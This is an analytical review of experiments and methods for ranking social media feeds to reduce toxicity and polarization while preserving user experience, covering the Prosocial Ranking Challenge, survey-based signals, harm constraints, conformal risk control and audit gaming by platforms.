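The finding needs replication. Of the 1,394 people who enrolled, only 664 were in the main analysis, although the treatment didn't affect who dropped out. The effect is also larger than that of going four weeks without Facebook, which the paper says improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. It would be strange if losing a small part of Facebook hurt people more than losing all of it helped them. The researchers suggest that quitting also removes other harms, such as unfavorable comparisons with friends, and this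 could outweigh the loneliness.

The earlier toxicity experiment found no significant effect on well-being, but only about half of its participants answered the final survey, so it could easily have missed an effect.

Even if hiding toxic posts makes some readers lonelier, it may protect other people. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues point to evidence that reducing hateful content online can reduce hate crimes offline. People spared an attack may never have used the platform, so a survey of its users could miss this benefit.

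The researchers suggest treating posts from peers more leniently than posts from influencers and institutions, or putting a warning on toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them. Giving users a choice had mixed results in *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content* (Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues, 2026), where participants saw identical posts from a fictional platform and half were offered a filter for toxic politics. Participants offered the filter were more satisfied with the platform, but those who accepted it rated the posts as more hostile than similar people who were not offered it.

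## Experiments that promote good content, and how they measured it

When a platform demotes a harmful post, the replacement comes from its usual ranking and may be dull or harmful in another way. Some researchers have tried choosing the replacement deliberately. This requires describing good content precisely enough for software to find it.

The largest of these experiments is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (March 2026). Its organizers ran a contest, judged by a panel of researchers, for algorithms that might improve relations between Democrats and Republicans. They then tested three of the entries and two algorithms they had chosen themselves.

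Between September 2024 and February 2025, 9,386 Americans used Facebook, X and Reddit with a browser extension installed. When a participant opened a feed, the extension fetched roughly the first 50 posts, sent their text to the researchers' server and displayed the list the server returned. The feeds of the 2,729 people in the control group also went through the server but came back unchanged, so a slower feed can't explain any difference between the groups.

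### Five definitions of good content

| Ranker | What it did to the feed | What it treated as good |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Reordered posts and comments | Reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Reordered posts and comments | The same qualities, minus a penalty for hostile or manipulative language |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of the posts | Posts that contradict stereotypes about Democrats or Republicans |
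| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts about political and social issues | Posts on such issues that average Republicans and average Democrats would both find valuable |
| Add News | Added news posts, up to 15% of the feed | Reports from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum |

The two bridging rankers rely on Perspective, a set of classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit, which helped to pay for testing them. The classifiers estimate how strongly each post shows the six good qualities, and Uprank Bridging sorts posts by the average. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic sorts them by:

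Score = B − ½P − ½T

*B* is the average of the good qualities. *P* covers manipulative appeals, such as fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage. *T* covers insults, threats and other toxic language.

A post about a hospital closure that opens with a moving personal story and ends in a tirade against the other party might have a *B* of 0.6, a *P* of 0.7 and a *T* of 0.5 (invented numbers). A calm question about the closure might have a *B* of 0.5, and a *P* and *T* of 0.1 each. Uprank Bridging puts the first post on top because its *B* is higher. With the penalties, the first post scores 0 and the question scores 0.4, so the question comes first.

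Both of these rankers select for a constructive style of writing, regardless of who approves of it. Diverse Approval is closer to the usual idea of bridging content, which people on opposing sides value. A language model predicted how valuable Republicans and Democrats would each find a post on a scale from 1 to 5, and the ranker accepted posts with at least a 3 from both. No Republicans or Democrats rated the posts themselves, and the researchers didn't systematically check the predictions.

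Challenging Stereotypes also used a language model to find surprising posts, such as ones about Texas producing more solar energy than California, or a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration. It rejected conspiracy theories, very gloomy posts, and posts that seemed designed to provoke outrage. Add News drew half of its stories from moderate outlets and a quarter each from the left and right, and matched them to topics already in the person's feed.

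### Less polarization and a worse experience

Participants answered surveys when they joined, just before the November election, and just before the January inauguration. The surveys measured affective polarization using an index that combines how warmly people feel towards each party and how comfortable they are having friends who support it. Affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations among people with altered feeds, compared with the control group.

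On the 100-point scale for warmth alone, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points, from an average of roughly 40, though this result is only marginally significant. The change is a little smaller than the 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues achieved by demoting hostile posts on X, and about as large as the gap's growth every two and a half years in recent decades.

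Part of the change seems to have come from people feeling cooler towards their own party. The index counts this as an improvement, just like feeling warmer towards the other party, but not everyone would agree that it is one.

The altered feeds had no detectable effect overall on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

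People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of the four Neely questions. The table shows the results for each ranker, with polarization and experience in standard deviations, time in minutes per day, and figures significant at the 5% level in bold.

| Ranker | Polarization | Experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
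| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Overall, as reported | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **−0.37** | **+0.32** | **−0.20** |

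Promoting bridging posts had a significant effect on polarization only when the ranker also demoted toxic ones. But the two bridging rankers differed by only 0.027 standard deviations, about one standard error, which could easily be due to chance, so the results don't show that demotion caused most of the effect. Add News reduced polarization just as much without demoting anything.

Demoting toxic posts also seems to have done little to reduce time spent on the platforms. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day with demotion and 0.30 without it, while time on X rose more with demotion than without it.

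The evidence that people's experience got worse is stronger than the evidence that polarization fell. Based on the reported margins of error, if the feeds had no effect, a fall in experience this large would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time, and a fall in polarization this large about 2% of the time. The study had ten planned main outcomes, and a strict correction for testing that many would set the significance threshold at 0.5%, which only the result for experience would meet.

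This loss could reflect more harm, less utility, or both. The index combines two Neely questions about harm (bad experiences and content that is bad for the world) with two about utility (learning something and connecting with others), and the published tables don't give separate results.

*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's post announcing its results, offers two possible explanations for the effect on experience: the team had little chance to test the rankers on users and improve them, and more news about the other party may be depressing. The paper adds that some rankers replaced posts from accounts people followed with posts from strangers. But the Diverse Approval ranker did this too, with no significant effect on experience, so replacing posts can't be the whole explanation.

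### Whether the platforms had room to improve

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge concludes that "we cannot assume that every platform is on the Pareto frontier" between what is good for society and what is good for business. On X, a change to the ranking both reduced polarization and increased the time people spent there, which would have been impossible if X had already been on that frontier.

Overall, use fell by about 7% on Facebook and by 11% on Reddit, and rose by 11% on X, relative to average use. Total time on the three platforms fell by 0.19 minutes a day, which was only marginally significant.

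These figures for time probably don't represent all five rankers. They are almost identical to the combined results for the two bridging rankers, whereas a simple average of all five would be −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit. This is probably because the statistical model compares people on the same date who are the same number of days into the experiment. The day count began in early September for the control group and the bridging rankers but in October for the other three, which left almost nobody in the control group to compare those three with. The survey results don't have this problem.

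The rise on X may also be less certain than it looks. The researchers calculated the margins of error for time with a method that uses the large number of days in the experiment. This increases statistical power, but it may understate the effect of lasting differences between people.

Before the experiment, participants' daily use of X had a standard deviation of about 23 minutes. If each person's average daily use then changed at random with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the average changes in two groups of 2,700 people would typically differ by about 0.27 minutes by chance alone, which is close to the reported effect of 0.32 minutes.

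The differences between rankers are another reason for caution. Challenging Stereotypes and Diverse Approval both replaced political posts and shared some sources, but time on X rose by 0.36 minutes with one and fell by 0.51 minutes with the other. The researchers don't know why the effects on time differed between platforms.

Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic is the best candidate for a change that X could make without much loss. It reduced polarization and increased time spent on X. It had no significant effect on experience, although the 95% confidence interval (about −0.053 to +0.021) includes a fall as large as the overall one. For Facebook, the same ranker looks more like a trade-off, because people spent less time there.

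However, the extension changed all three platforms at once, so nobody can tell how much of the fall in polarization came from X. Among people who hadn't used X before the experiment, polarization fell by only 0.015 standard deviations. This wasn't statistically significant, but leaving out X users also cut the sample by almost half.

The extension worked only in desktop browsers, and participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. Someone who grew bored with Facebook on a laptop could have switched to the phone app, where the feed was unchanged and the researchers couldn't record the time spent.

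The researchers expect that a platform adopting these rankers would reduce polarization more than the experiment did. The platform could change feeds on phones, less polarized users might share less polarizing posts, and politicians and journalists might write differently to reach more people. This is reasonable, but some of the same changes could increase the loss in user experience. Writers might also learn to add a compassionate opening to an otherwise hostile post, as in the hospital closure example.

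Add News was the only ranker whose main purpose was to inform people. It added reports from reliable outlets, which most people would call good content. Its users became less polarized, but they had a worse experience and were no better than the control group at telling true headlines from false ones. The researchers would have missed all three results if they had counted only the news stories they added.

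### Quality scores and surveys inside companies

Companies have tried several other ways of recognizing good content. The review by Cunningham and colleagues (preprint 2024, journal version 2025) separates what workshop participants reported from what is publicly documented.

A quality score rates an item regardless of who is viewing it. Google pays people to rate search results, LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice, and Facebook has compared a website's clicks from Facebook with its traffic from other sources. A site that depends almost entirely on Facebook for visitors may be producing clickbait.

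Public evidence that quality scores help retention comes mainly from two companies. Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, these users were viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above a comparison group's.

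Both companies would have reached the wrong conclusion from a test lasting a few weeks. However, the evidence comes from leaked documents, a journalist's book and an account by a YouTube executive, so outsiders can't check the methods in detail.

Another quality score measures how varied an item's audience is. In 2020, Facebook found that comments that attracted a politically diverse audience tended to be more respectful and helpful than those that attracted like-minded people. This signal came from real users, whereas the Diverse Approval ranker relied on a language model's guesses about users.

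Surveys about individual items give users more say in what counts as good, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used them. Their results depend heavily on wording. "Worth your time" is such a low bar that most people give a post 4 or 5 out of 5. To get more useful answers, YouTube has offered mostly positive options, ranging from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

According to Cunningham and colleagues, a company can also look for a harmless-sounding question to ask users whose answers justify a more controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. In such a case, users may appear to decide what counts as good content when the company has already decided.

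Surveys can help reduce harm. When Facebook added predicted answers to the survey question "worth your time" to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test.

Signals of dislike can also help platforms find better posts. In 2022, Facebook began testing a model that predicted when users would dismiss a post, for example by clicking the X in its corner. Using the model in ranking reduced viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10% and raised the share of posts that people considered worth their time by 3.3%. This is consistent with the idea that avoiding what people reject leaves more of what they value, at least for the kinds of posts Facebook tested.

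Companies have had less success improving broad measures of well-being or satisfaction. Changes to ranking typically move these measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its feed and found no difference in general well-being.

The effects in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are also this size, which is why it needed so many participants. Researchers would need about 17,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations from a single survey. Also surveying people before the change reduces that number, but a company still couldn't test hundreds of ranking weights this way. One platform at the workshop had concluded that "a narrow scope works". Platforms can reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers, for example, but making people happier in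 general is very hard.

Several platforms told the workshop that predicted answers to at least one of their item surveys correlated with long-term retention. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

### Asking people whether they will come back

Bakhshi and colleagues at Meta asked people right after a recommended video how likely they were to come back to the platform for similar posts. They call the answer Retentive Relevance. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025, and surveyed other users about whether a video was worth their time or matched their interests.

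The researchers then tried to predict who would return the next day. A model based on past behavior and other data was right 78% of the time. Adding a person's answer to the new question raised this to 83%, while answers to the other two surveys made no significant difference. The new question was particularly useful for people who had not used the platform much, because the company had less of their behavior to learn from.

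The team then trained a simple model to predict how other users would answer. It used the predicted probability of a positive answer, *p*, to adjust each video's score:

- If *p* is above 0.76, the system adds a fixed bonus.
- If *p* is below 0.38, it subtracts a penalty that grows as *p* falls.
- If *p* is in between, the score stays the same.

The paper gives the thresholds but not the size of the adjustments. If the bonus were 0.1 and the penalty 0.5 × (0.38 − *p*), a video with a *p* of 0.8 would gain 0.1 and one with a *p* of 0.18 would lose 0.1. The middle band prevents uncertain predictions from changing the feed.

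The team tested the adjustment on live users for 14 days. The table gives the results as relative changes. The paper also calls them percentage points, which wouldn't make sense for sessions per user.

| Measure | Change | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
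| Negative feedback | −1.53% | ±0.10 |
| "Not interested" | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

In this test, one platform reduced signs of harm and increased use at the same time. The gain in use was tiny, about three extra sessions per 10,000, and could be close to zero. The reductions in complaints were larger and more certain. Because the system both promoted and demoted videos, the test can't separate the effects of the two.

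Bakhshi and colleagues say that optimizing for Retentive Relevance naturally aligns user experience, platform growth and content quality. But a video that brings people back isn't necessarily good for them. The person with an eating disorder who wants more diet videos could sincerely answer "very likely", and the system would then promote more of them. The survey may be a better guide to retention than clicks, but retention mainly measures the benefit to the company.

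The test also ended too soon to show long-term effects. The 2025 preprint presented the measure as capturing "long-term user satisfaction and retention". In the version published in May 2026, Bakhshi and colleagues describe the results more modestly as "short-horizon retention outcomes". YouTube's watch time took up to three months to recover, so 14 days could miss a later gain or loss.

### Ranking by what people say they want

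A platform could instead ask people what they want to see, without mentioning whether they will return. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets in Twitter's ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about each tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

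Overall, people wanted the tweets in the ranked feed slightly more than the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets that Twitter selected were much angrier. Tweets in the ranked feed also expressed more hostility towards the other political side, and the political ones left readers feeling worse about that side.

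The researchers then built a third feed from the answers. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The feed contained the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about 20, with ties broken at random.

This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's ranking, and the feed contained fewer tweets from people on that side.

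This may be a clear improvement for readers, but the people under attack might see no improvement, because a feed that follows each reader's wishes will keep showing insults to those who enjoy them. The stated-preference feed also did not significantly improve how readers felt about either side, compared with Twitter's ranking.

Milli and colleagues largely solved this problem by breaking ties in favor of tweets without hostility instead of at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving readers more tweets from their own side.

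The change did not lower stated preference, because it only affected choices between tweets with the same score. Ties are common with only three possible scores, so there are many opportunities to reduce harm this way. A more detailed survey might show that readers slightly preferred some of the hostile tweets, in which case removing them would slightly lower stated preference.

The study only simulated the new feeds, so it can't show whether people using them would have spent less time on Twitter or come back less often. The researchers also had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked half of them. A platform could search a much larger pool for civil posts from the other side.

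### Enjoyable feeds and accurate beliefs

*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Finkel and colleagues, 2026) tested three feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build ranking algorithms. The study randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to use one of the feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another was chronological, and the third limited posts from extremely active users, reduced toxicity and promoted constructive discussion.

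The engagement feed increased moralized, emotional and partisan content by 5.1% before the election and 23.1% after it, compared with the chronological feed. The redesigned feed had about 6% to 7% less of this content than the engagement feed. It helped people judge more accurately what others consider acceptable in political discussion, but it didn't significantly reduce hostility between the parties.

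Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for Social Media* says the redesign made social media more enjoyable. In the detailed results, people rated the posts in the redesigned feed as slightly less enjoyable, but their enjoyment of Bluesky as a whole stayed the same or improved. After the election, the engagement feed reduced overall enjoyment. A company that surveyed people only about individual posts might therefore have rejected the redesign.

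The losses from reducing toxic content may also affect few people. Only 13.6% of participants engaged with any toxic content, and the most active 5% accounted for three-quarters of that engagement.

This experiment is weaker evidence about the frontier at a large company because the researchers built the engagement feed themselves, and it may have been easier to improve on than one that a platform has refined for years. According to Northwestern University (2026), users also had a positive experience with the chronological feed, so they may not have needed the redesign to be happier than they were with the engagement feed.

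Enjoyment can also be a misleading measure of utility. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2026) compared several ranking methods in a controlled experiment and measured how much people agreed and how accurate their beliefs were. One method favored posts that different groups approved of, and another, intelligence-based ranking, was meant to make judgments more accurate.

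University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* found partial support for the idea that one alternative ranking method increases agreement and another increases accuracy. Personalized ranking by engagement left people with more polarized and less accurate beliefs than any other method tested. But people liked the posts it chose and rated those feeds as more "insightful", so a platform that relied on such ratings would have chosen the method that left people with the least accurate beliefs.

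## Writing the objective: weights, limits and filters

Once a platform has chosen a measure of value, its engineers have to decide how harm counts against that value. They could subtract harm from value, limit the total harm in a feed, or exclude any post that is too harmful.

### Three rules for the same five posts

A weighted sum gives each post the score *v* − *w* × *h*, where *v* is its value, *h* is its harm, and *w* is the amount of value that offsets one unit of harm. The system shows the two posts with the highest scores.

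| Post | Value | Harm | Score with a weight of 0.3 | Score with a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 7.6 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 7.1 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

With a weight of 1, the system shows B and C, for a total value of 14 and a total harm of 3. With a weight of 0.3, it shows A and B, the same posts it would show with a weight of 0. A drops out only when the weight passes 0.5, and B when it passes about 1.33. A company could therefore raise its weight from 0 to 0.4 and truthfully announce that it penalizes harm, even though this feed would show the same posts.

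A limit works on the whole feed. The system picks the posts with the highest total value, as long as their total harm is no more than some number *L*:

Maximize Σ*v*, subject to Σ*h* ≤ *L*

A limit of 3 gives B and C, the same pair as a weight of 1. A limit of 8 gives A and C, with a value of 16. No weight produces that pair, because A and C would both need to score higher than B, and at every weight at least one of them scores lower.

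A filter removes every post whose harm is above a threshold and ranks the rest by value. If the threshold is zero, C and D remain at the top, with a value of 10 and no harm.

| Rule | What someone has to specify |
|---|---|
| Weight | How much value makes up for one unit of harm |
| Limit | How much harm is acceptable in a whole feed |
| Filter | How much harm makes a single post unacceptable |

The filter requires the least information about harm, only which side of the threshold a post falls on. The limit assumes that harms add up, and the weight also assumes that value and harm can be traded at a fixed rate. All three rules need value scores, since nothing else distinguishes C from E.

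The rules also respond differently when the pool changes. If A's value increases from 10 to 15, perhaps because a rumor has caught on, a weight of 1 lets it into the feed and total harm rises from 3 to 8. A limit of 3 keeps A out, but the feed's value is then 14 instead of the 21 that A and C would have provided. As the pool changes from day to day, harm varies under a fixed weight and lost value varies under a fixed limit.

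Harm scores can also be wrong. The next table shows what each rule selects when a classifier misses A's harm completely, and when it wrongly gives C a harm of 1. The totals use the true scores.

| Classifier's mistake | Weight of 1 | Limit of 3 | Filter at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B, C (value 14, harm 3) | B, C (value 14, harm 3) | C, D (value 10, harm 0) |
| A scored 0 instead of 8 | A, C (value 16, harm 8) | A, B (value 18, harm 11) | A, C (value 16, harm 8) |
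| C scored 1 instead of 0 | B, C (value 14, harm 3) | B, D (value 12, harm 3) | D, E (value 6, harm 0) |

The limit does worst when the classifier misses a harmful post. A then appears to use none of the allowance, which leaves room for B as well. The filter does worst when the classifier flags a harmless post, because it removes C over a single unit of harm. A company with a poor classifier has to decide which mistake it would rather make.

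None of the rules helps with a harm that nobody has scored, such as lost sleep. The theorem on incomplete objectives is about this problem.

### A limit calibrated on users' feedback

The limit failed in this example because the system relied on its harm scores being accurate. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) propose a way to set a threshold that works even when the scores are poor. They use conformal risk control, a statistical method that tests a rule on past data and tightens it until the error rate is low enough. The risk here is the share of recommendations that a user flags as unwanted, for example by pressing a "Do not recommend" button.

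The data come from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. Only about 29% of users flagged anything during a month in 2022, and more than 95% of those users flagged fewer than one video in a hundred. People watched flagged and unflagged videos for similar proportions of their length, so watch time could not replace the flags. About 8% of the users who gave negative feedback saw a video again after flagging it.

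The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the largest acceptable share of unwanted recommendations, α.
2. Score every candidate item, for example by the estimated probability that the user won't flag it.
3. Set aside data on *n* past users whose flags are known. This is the calibration set.
4. For each possible threshold λ, work out what the system would have shown these users and what share they flagged. The average share is R̂(λ).
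5. Choose the lowest threshold that satisfies the formula below.
6. For each new user, remove all candidates that score below the threshold and rank the rest by predicted watch time.

[*n*/(*n* + 1)] × R̂(λ) + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

The second term is a safety margin, included because the next user might flag everything. With 999 past users and a target of 2%, the observed share can be at most about 1.9%. With 49 past users, the margin alone is 2%, so the observed share would have to be zero.

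The procedure guarantees that the expected share of unwanted recommendations for a new user is at most α with any scoring model, even a bad one. If the scores barely separate wanted videos from unwanted ones, the procedure picks a high threshold and removes many wanted videos too, which reduces utility.

This result depends on three main assumptions. New users must resemble the calibration users closely enough that every ordering of their combined data is equally likely. Some threshold must be strict enough to meet the target, and the share of unwanted items must never rise as the threshold rises.

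Removing items can increase the share of unwanted items in a list, although De Toni and colleagues argue that it can't. In one of their own examples, an unwanted video has a score of 5 and three acceptable videos each have a score of 1. Without a threshold, 25% of the list is unwanted. A threshold of 2 removes the three acceptable videos, and the share rises to 100%. In a footnote, they suggest judging each threshold by the highest share found at any stricter one.

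In the example, the only way to get the unwanted share below 10% is to remove all four videos, so a filter can leave the user with an empty list. Their solution is to fill the gaps with videos the user has already watched and not flagged.

In tests on the Kuaishou data, the share of unwanted videos fell by at least the intended amount with all four scoring models. As the target became stricter, removing videos without replacing them sharply reduced ranking quality. Replacing them preserved more of that quality, but the list included fewer of the new videos that users would have liked. Eliminating unwanted videos entirely required removing or replacing every recommendation.

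The system also had to choose replacements carefully. When it reused any unflagged video, including ones users had skipped, it missed its target because some users flagged the video the second time they saw it.

The guarantee applies to unwanted recommendations, which are not always the harmful ones. Someone with an eating disorder who wants diet videos won't flag them. The guarantee also holds only on average across users, so a few people could still see many unwanted videos.

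Another problem with a single threshold for everyone is that people who flag a lot have a large influence on it. In *With a Little Help From My Friends*, De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026) simulated a group using this influence deliberately. A coordinated 1% of users could reduce the quality of everyone else's rankings by up to 20%, although the worst case assumed that they knew the platform's internal risk scores. Up to 80% of recommendations were then videos that people had already seen.

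The rate of unwanted recommendations fell during these attacks, so an auditor who looked only at that rate would have recorded an improvement. Heavy users of the button could have a similar effect without meaning any harm.

Giving each user a separate threshold largely solved the problem in the simulations, because one person's flags then affected only that person's feed. But the formula then needs enough data on each user. For a target of 1%, the safety margin alone requires at least 99 past observations per user. De Toni and colleagues suggest starting new users with a preset tolerance and adjusting it as they provide feedback.

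### When harmless recommendations increase harm

Controlling what a platform recommends may not be enough to prevent harm, because people also find harmful content elsewhere. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2024) models a recommender that never suggests anything harmful but can still make harm more likely by changing what its users look for.

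In their model, a list of numbers *u* describes a user's tastes, and a similar list *v* describes each item. An item's appeal is e^(*u*·*v*), which is large when the tastes and the item match. The user either picks one of the recommended items or ignores them and chooses from everything available, on or off the platform, including harmful items:

P(click) = S/(S + c)

P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) × (appeal of harmful items)/(appeal of all items)

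S is the total appeal of the recommended items, and *c* is a constant that determines how often people ignore them. After each choice, the user's tastes move towards the chosen item:

New *u* = β*u*₀ + α*v* + (1 − α − β)*u*

Here *u*₀ is the user's underlying taste, β is how strongly that taste pulls the user back, and α is how strongly the chosen item attracts the user. (This α is unrelated to the target in the previous method.) The recommender's objective is to maximize P(click) − λP(harm), where λ is the penalty on harm.

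If tastes are treated as fixed, harmful items make up a constant share of what people find for themselves, and the recommender can reduce harm only by getting more clicks. Chee and colleagues prove that the best policy in this case is to recommend whatever the user is most likely to click, no matter how large the penalty for harm is, so adding a penalty would not change the feed.

Suppose a user likes cars, and the harmful content is footage that glamorizes street racing. The numbers are invented, and the chance of a click stays constant for simplicity.

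| Recommendation | Chance of a click | Harmful share of other choices, now | Chance of harm, now | Harmful share of other choices, later | Chance of harm, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car stunts | 82% | 10% | 1.8% | 50% | 9% |
| Car repairs | 80% | 10% | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |

Unlike the repair videos, the stunts gradually give the user a taste for racing, though they look better on both counts when judged by the user's current tastes.

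The penalty still has no effect under a more careful method that alternates between finding the best recommendations for the user's current tastes and calculating the tastes those recommendations would produce, because tastes are still held fixed whenever the system chooses. It recommends stunts, the user comes to like stunts more, and it recommends stunts again. Chee and colleagues prove that this method can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

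Their own method works out which tastes a user would eventually settle into under a given policy, and how a small change in the policy would alter those tastes. It then improves the policy step by step. They prove that only one settled state exists under certain conditions, but the steps may lead to a good policy rather than the best one.

The method was tested on users simulated from MovieLens film ratings. A film counted as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" in any category, such as violence or drugs. The table shows the long-run chances of a click and of harm for three of the five genres.

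| Genre | Tastes treated as fixed | Alternating steps | Long-run method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 77.8% click, 7.1% harm | 77.4% click, 7.0% harm | 81.0% click, 5.5% harm |
| Sci-fi | 74.9% click, 5.4% harm | 74.2% click, 5.5% harm | 81.2% click, 3.7% harm |
| Fantasy | 60.3% click, 4.0% harm | 66.2% click, 3.4% harm | 64.9% click, 3.4% harm |

In action and sci-fi, the long-run method produced more clicks and less harm than either alternative. The paper reports this for every genre, but in its figures for fantasy, the alternating steps produced slightly more clicks than the long-run method, with the same rate of harm.

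The simulation shows that a recommender can reduce harm without losing clicks if people's tastes move towards what they watch, but it doesn't show that real people behave this way. Some may get tired of car videos and look for something else, a possibility the paper leaves for future work.

The method also steers people's tastes on purpose. Chee and colleagues cite researchers who consider it manipulation when recommendations shift what people want. However, a recommender still influences tastes when its design doesn't account for that influence, as the stunt videos show.

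Changing tastes are also a problem for conformal risk control, because last month's flags may not predict what people will find unwanted next month. De Toni and colleagues (2025) assume that these preferences are stable and list changing preferences as a topic for later research. A platform using their method would therefore have to keep recalculating the threshold.

### When the harm measure becomes a target

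A platform that has to meet a target for harm may find it easier to lower its measured harm than to make its feed less harmful. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies an auditor who uses a classifier to score posts from 0 to 1 and approves a platform if the average score is low enough.

Suppose two advertisements for a bogus cancer cure make the same claim in different words. The classifier gives one a score of 0.95 and the other 0.15. If the auditor allows an average of 0.15, a platform could show only the second advertisement and pass, even though every post would be harmful.

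Burnat and Davidson propose grouping versions that mean the same thing and giving each one the highest score in its group. Both versions of the advertisement then score 0.95, and swapping them gains nothing. They prove that this limits the harmful share of what people see:

Harmful share ≤ M/α + η

M is the average score under the new rule. To find α, the auditor takes the highest score in each harmful group and uses the lowest of these. The last term, η, allows for posts that the auditor has labeled or grouped wrongly.

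The rule was tested on an invented catalog of ten items, with an allowed average of 0.20 and no labeling errors. The platform chose the mix of items that gave it the most utility, such as engagement, while still passing the audit.

| Score given to each version | Guaranteed maximum harmful share | Actual harmful share | Platform's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | None | 100% | 0.820 |
| Average of its group | 42% | 14.6% | 0.683 |
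| Highest in its group | 23.5% | 7.4% | 0.672 |

The stricter rule cut the harmful share by more than 90 percentage points and reduced the platform's utility by 18%. The harmful items in this catalog were also the most profitable, so the platform had to give up utility to reduce harm, a trade-off it could avoid under the weaker audit.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the classifier and the groups. If every version of some harmful post scores 0.05 or less, the formula gives a maximum harmful share of 400%, which sets no limit. High average labeling accuracy doesn't guarantee a small η, because a platform could fill its feed with the few posts that were labeled wrongly. The paper doesn't cover other ways to game an audit, such as lobbying for weaker rules.

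These problems matter because regulators are starting to rely on such measures. Burnat and Davidson report that Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, names personalized recommendations in its child-safety rules as a main way children encounter harmful content. In a 2025 consultation on further measures, Ofcom recommended that platforms collect safety metrics when they test changes to their recommenders. It also warned about gaming, though it meant gaming by users.

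In 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines on protecting minors. The Digital Services Act also requires yearly risk assessments to cover deliberate manipulation of a service, including coordinated activity like the false flagging in the Kuaishou simulations.

These duties cover harms to reduce but don't include any benefits to pursue. Ofcom's *Evaluating recommender systems in relation to illegal and harmful content* (2023) acknowledges that recommenders help people find content they love and creators find an audience. But the research it introduces covers how to uncover risks through trials, surveys and other tests.

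Regulators have good reason not to define what makes a feed good, since few people would want a government to rank harmless posts. But they could ask platforms to report a measure of utility next to each measure of harm. This would help show whether a platform had met its target for reducing harm by making the feed worse, without telling the platform what to recommend.

### Letting users set the weights

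If neither regulators nor companies should decide for everyone what is good, users could decide for themselves. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that ranks posts on X by 19 values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure.

A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. Users give each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system adds up the results:

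Score = Σ weight × rating

Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement a weight of −0.5. A post about a neighbor's kindness that rates 5 for caring scores 5. A boast about a promotion that rates 6 for achievement scores −3. News that a charity has won an award might rate 4 for both and score 2.

The ratings were about as reliable as a person's. They differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while individual raters differed from the other raters' average by 1.07.

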